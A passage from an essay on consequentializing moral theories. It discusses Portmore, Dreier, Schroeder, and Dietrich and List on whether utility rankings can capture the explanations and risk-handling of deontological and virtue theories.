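Portmore and others believe it has that support. They think something about consequentialism is compelling even where utilitarianism's verdicts are terrible, and they want to combine it with more sensible verdicts. The obvious candidate for this compelling idea is that it is always permissible to bring about the best outcome. But this doesn't help if "best" means impartially best, because Abe must keep his promise even when breaking it would prevent two other people from breaking theirs.

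Portmore suggested in 2007 that the compelling idea concerns what the agent has most reason to want, which can differ from person to person. Dreier, for example, finds it plausible that I should care more about my children's safety than about your children's, and that you should do the opposite. But Benjamin Sachs noticed that opponents of consequentialism can accept the same ranking. They can agree that Abe ought to prefer the outcome in which he keeps his promise, and still think he should keep it because he made it.

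To avoid this, Portmore later treats consequentialism as a claim about explanation, that acts are right or wrong because of the agent's reasons for preferring some outcomes to others. This claim distinguishes consequentialism from its rivals, but matching verdicts can't support it, because the rivals give the same verdicts.

People who want a better theory may not even want a perfect match. Suppose a theory requires me to turn my daughter in to the police, though it seems that I ought to prefer the outcome in which I don't. We could match the theory's verdict by claiming that I ought to prefer turning her in. Portmore's method instead lets us revise either judgement until our beliefs fit together, so we might decide that the theory was wrong about what I should do.

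Schroeder thinks the exchange may not be worthwhile for people who already find another explanation compelling. Contractualists, for example, may be more attached to the idea that right acts are ones people could agree on. The ranking may also be hard to believe. If a theory forbids lying now even to prevent many later lies, its counterpart must rank a lie told now as far worse than an identical lie told next week. Such a ranking is harmless as a device for matching verdicts, but few people would accept it as an account of what is good.

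### Two names for one theory

Dreier argues that theories with the same verdicts don't really compete. He thinks they differ much as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit do, which are two descriptions of the same temperature. Suppose I call equality a good feature of outcomes, while you say it isn't good but helps make the acts that produce it right. If equality affects what we should do in the same way on both views, it is hard to see what we disagree about.

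Dreier extends this to whole theories with an idea from Philippa Foot. Foot doubted that we have any notion of a good outcome before we have a moral theory, and Dreier suspects that whatever notion we do have has too little content to distinguish it from the notion of what to choose. "She ought to choose the best outcome" would then be true by definition and, as Schroeder notes, too trivial to explain why consequentialism is attractive.

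Schroeder replies that goodness may be only one of the things that make an act worth choosing. Nozick considered a theory on which we should maximize the happiness of all living beings but never sacrifice a human being for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in degrees, and we can trade one creature's happiness for another's. The constraint only divides acts into those that violate it and those that don't. Someone who holds this theory therefore has good reason to call only happiness "good".

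Combining good results and constraints in one ranking can hide a moral difference. Suppose a doctor secretly vaccinates children against their parents' wishes, and the benefits fall just short of justifying it. According to many theories of duty, she acts wrongly but produces a better result than if she had respected their wishes. A rich man who gives slightly too little to charity also acts wrongly, but his result is worse than if he had done his duty. In a single ranking, both acts come just below the permissible ones. Schroeder thinks the difference may matter for punishment, forgiveness and compensation. We can recover it only from the two separate rankings.

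Shyam Nair raises another objection, using an example of Frank Jackson's that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. If I raise both arms, wonderful things will happen. If I raise neither, or only the right, the results will be acceptable, but if I raise only the left, they will be dreadful. I am free to raise both, but I know that if I raise the left I won't in fact raise the right. Some philosophers conclude that I ought not to raise my left arm, because the result would be dreadful, and others that I ought to, because it is part of the best thing I could do. The two groups agree about how good every outcome is but disagree about the act, so "has the best outcome" can't mean "ought to be done". The example undermines Dreier's reason for thinking that theories with identical verdicts can't differ, but it doesn't show that they can, since these two views give different verdicts.

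In *What Matters and How it Matters*, Dietrich and List (2017) compare the dispute to one about science. Two scientific theories can predict all the same observations but explain them differently. People who regard theories as tools for prediction needn't choose between them, while scientific realists think at most one explanation is true. Similarly, Dreier's conclusion is reasonable for someone who wants only verdicts from a moral theory, but not for someone who thinks acts are right or wrong for particular reasons.

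### The victim and the clean hands

If explanations matter, a utility function may give the right verdicts and still get the explanation backwards. E. F. Carritt in 1928 and W. D. Ross in 1939 argued that even if broken promises are bad, they are bad only because breaking a promise is wrong. Consequentialists reverse this when they explain the wrongness by the badness.

Portmore thinks his opponents have the order backwards. In his view, reasons for acting come from reasons for wanting what the act would achieve. His page *My Views* quotes Allen Wood, who writes that when a Kantian decides what to do, the reason for setting an end is the reason for the action. But Wood adds that morality may require us to have certain ends. In that case a moral requirement comes before the reason to want the end, though the requirement is about what to aim at, not which act to perform.

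Christopher Howard made a more specific objection in 2021. Suppose the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. Howard thinks you must refuse because the sixth person has a kind of value that makes it wrong to use her as a mere means. He argues that consequentialists have to appeal instead to a self-indulgent preference for not doing the killing yourself. The captain's function faces the same objection, since it assigns −1 to outcomes in which *she* kills someone and doesn't count killings by other people.

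Portmore replies that the explanation can begin with the victim and still include your preferences. On his account, her value gives you a duty to respect her. Because of that duty, you ought to prefer the outcome in which you don't use her, and because you ought to prefer it, killing her is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees with him, on the grounds that a reason can have its source in the victim and still apply to you indirectly. This answers the charge of self-indulgence, but it doesn't show that the explanation has to include preferences. A Kantian can explain the wrongness of killing the victim directly by respect for her, and the captain's −1 is consistent with both accounts.

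A simple concern for clean hands also gives the wrong verdicts in some cases. If you will kill two people next week unless you kill one today, killing one would leave your hands cleaner, but many people think you still must not do it. A utility function can match this judgment by giving extra weight to what you do now, as it did for the woman who expected to lie later. It is less clear why you should prefer killing two people later to killing one today, and according to the encyclopedia, consequentialists still have to answer that question.

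Even when two theories currently agree about every act, differences in their explanations can have practical effects. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone who thinks happiness should be maximized because God wills it. If she became convinced that God wanted us to torture children for fun, she would have to conclude that torturing them was right, whereas a utilitarian with the same belief about God would not.

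### Can we trust the function about risk?

Other philosophers want a utility function only as a tool. According to *What Would Lewis Do?*, under 24% of the professional philosophers surveyed in 2009 accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, while something like standard decision theory has wide support, at least as a useful model. Lazar calls his interest in consequentializing "purely instrumental". He starts with his theory's verdicts in cases where all the facts are known, represents them by a ranking, and uses decision theory to work out what to do when the facts are uncertain.

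Mark Colyvan, Damian Cox and Katie Steele studied how well this works in *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions* (2010). They conclude that standard decision theory is neither exclusively consequentialist nor entirely neutral, since it fits some versions of duty ethics and virtue ethics better than others. They also warn that a model with the right verdicts may leave out people's motives and how they think. In a passage that Schroeder quotes, they admit they had to "shoehorn" these theories into the framework, and that their models misrepresent or obscure the justifications the theories' adherents would give.

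*Decision-Theoretic Virtue Ethics* (Wedgwood, 2023) tries to combine virtue ethics with the idea that expected value should guide us. As Egan (2023) explains in *Comments on Ralph Wedgwood, “Decision-Theoretic Virtue Ethics”*, the model evaluates an act by each virtue separately and then combines the results using weights. Suppose a friend asks what you think of her novel. Frank criticism scores 8 for honesty and 2 for kindness, while vague praise scores 3 and 6. If honesty counts twice as much as kindness, criticism totals 18 and praise totals 12, so the model favors criticism. But a fixed weight for each virtue doesn't suit a theory on which the value of one virtue depends on the presence of another. Many people would say, for instance, that steady nerves make a surgeon's conduct more admirable but not a burglar's.

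Colyvan, Cox and Steele also ask how a believer in duties would rank an act that is equally likely to fulfil an obligation or to be morally neutral. They think raising such questions is an advantage of their method. Schroeder objects that the question may not make sense to a Kantian who judges an act by its maxim, the principle on which the agent acts. If an obligation is to act on a certain maxim, an act either fulfils it or doesn't, whatever its outcome.

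As the example of Ruth and her letters showed, a utility function can give the right verdict on every certain outcome and still leave a risky choice open. Settling that choice often requires the explanation that the function leaves out. Suppose two captains agree that, when the facts are known, killing a swimmer is wrong unless it saves more than 1,000 people. The first thinks it is wrong because the swimmer dies, and the second because it treats him as an obstacle. A function with a penalty of 1,000 for killing the swimmer gives both captains' verdicts in these cases.

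Now suppose there is a shape in the water with a one-in-ten chance of being a swimmer, and steering through it is the only way to save 150 people. The expected penalty is 100, so under the function, both captains should go. That seems reasonable for the first, since a one-in-ten chance of a death plausibly counts a tenth as much as a certain death. The second could reply, with Tenenbaum, that disrespect needn't shrink in proportion to the risk. If she had sounded the horn, looked through her binoculars and done everything else she could, going ahead might not be disrespectful at all. Applying the expected penalty to her theory assumes that disrespect is proportional to risk, an issue that didn't arise when the outcomes were certain.

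Lazar is better placed than most to deal with this, because he builds his function from the strength of an agent's reasons and lets disrespect towards the victim change the utility of a killing. Schroeder finds Lazar's limited use of the method more promising than general claims about its benefits. We can also test such a function on risky cases that weren't used to build it but where the theory's supporters feel sure of the answer, like Jill's choice between the three drugs. If the theory doesn't cover risky choices, the function extends it, and the theory's supporters are free to reject the extension.

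A tool can also influence the people who use it. Schroeder gives the example of disability-adjusted life years, a measure of the healthy life people lose to illness, which economists use to compare health programmes. Its basic form ignores how benefits are distributed, so a year of healthy life counts the same whether it goes to someone badly off or to someone who has already had plenty. Economists know how to add a concern for distribution, but in 1996 Christopher Murray decided to leave it out because the evidence was conflicting and the basis for such concerns contentious. He did so even though he cited much evidence that most people care about distribution. Schroeder thinks decision-makers who relied on such figures have probably paid too little attention to distribution as a result.

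### Recording what matters

Dietrich and List propose a format that keeps some of the explanation. They represent a theory by a list of the properties that matter in each context and a relation that determines which sets of properties outweigh which. For a context K, let N(x, K) be the set of relevant properties that option x has there, and let ⊵ mean "weighs at least as much as". Then x is permissible if

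N(x, K) ⊵ N(y, K) for every available option y

The format can handle theories that no ranking of options can represent. In an example from Amartya Sen, it is rude to take the biggest piece of cake. When there are three pieces, you may take the medium or the small one, but if the big piece is gone, you must take the small one. No utility function for pieces of cake allows this, because the medium and small pieces would have to tie in the first case but not in the second. Dietrich and List can say that what matters is politeness, a property that a piece has or lacks depending on what else is on the plate.

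They treat one of Temkin's circular rankings similarly, drawing on work by Alex Voorhoeve. Suppose we can help only one of these groups.

| Option | Total welfare |
|---|---|
| Cure one young person of a terminal illness | 5,000 |
| Save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment | 10,000 |
| Save several billion people from a very slight impairment | 15,000 |

Many people would choose the 10,000 over the one and the billions over the 10,000, but the one over the billions. Dietrich and List suggest that two properties matter: total welfare, and whether a choice is disrespectful. A choice is disrespectful if somebody loses very much more by it than anyone would lose by the alternative. Helping the billions is disrespectful only when we could have cured the dying person instead. If any respectful choice is better than any disrespectful one, and total welfare otherwise decides, we get all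 three judgements without ranking the options in a circle. We also get a prediction for when all three options are available. Helping the billions is then disrespectful, so we should save the 10,000.

A utility function could do the same if we counted disrespect as part of the outcomes and subtracted, say, 20,000 for it. Helping the billions would then score −5,000 whenever we could have cured the dying person. But we couldn't tell from that number alone whether the option was disrespectful or just did very little good, whereas Dietrich and List's format distinguishes the two.

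It can also represent a disagreement between theories with identical verdicts. On one version of egoism, only Ann's welfare matters when Ann chooses, and only Bob's matters when Bob chooses. On another, the same thing matters for everybody, namely the chooser's own welfare. Ann and Bob should do the same things on both versions, but what matters varies from person to person only on the first. However, the format doesn't settle Howard's dispute with Portmore. It can record that "the chooser kills someone" is a relevant property, but not whether this matters directly because of the victim or because of what the chooser ought to prefer.

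The format requires someone to decide which properties to admit. Properties such as "being the medium piece when there are three pieces on the plate" raise the same problem as outcomes that include the whole menu, since they let us reproduce any set of verdicts without explaining them. Dietrich and List would exclude such artificial properties, but they have no formal test for which properties are natural enough to keep. The choice of properties also affects how we classify a theory. For example, we can turn a theory with several values into one with a single value by treating each combination of properties as one new property.

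The format is also less useful for dealing with risk than a von Neumann–Morgenstern function. Dietrich and List describe a choice about whether to build a flood barrier.

| Option | Payoff if there is a flood | Payoff if there is no flood |
|---|---|---|
| Build the barrier | −100 | −100 |
| Don't build it | −1,000 | 0 |

If the relevant property is the best possible result, we shouldn't build, because 0 is better than −100. If it is the largest possible regret, we should build, because that regret is 100 if we build and 900 if we don't. If it is the expected payoff, we should build when the chance of a flood is above 10%. The format represents all three rules equally well, so we can't use it to decide which one a theory of duty should adopt. With a von Neumann–Morgenstern function, we can decide whether to build once we have the utilities and the probability of a flood, but only because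 we have already accepted its rule of averaging utilities weighted by probability.
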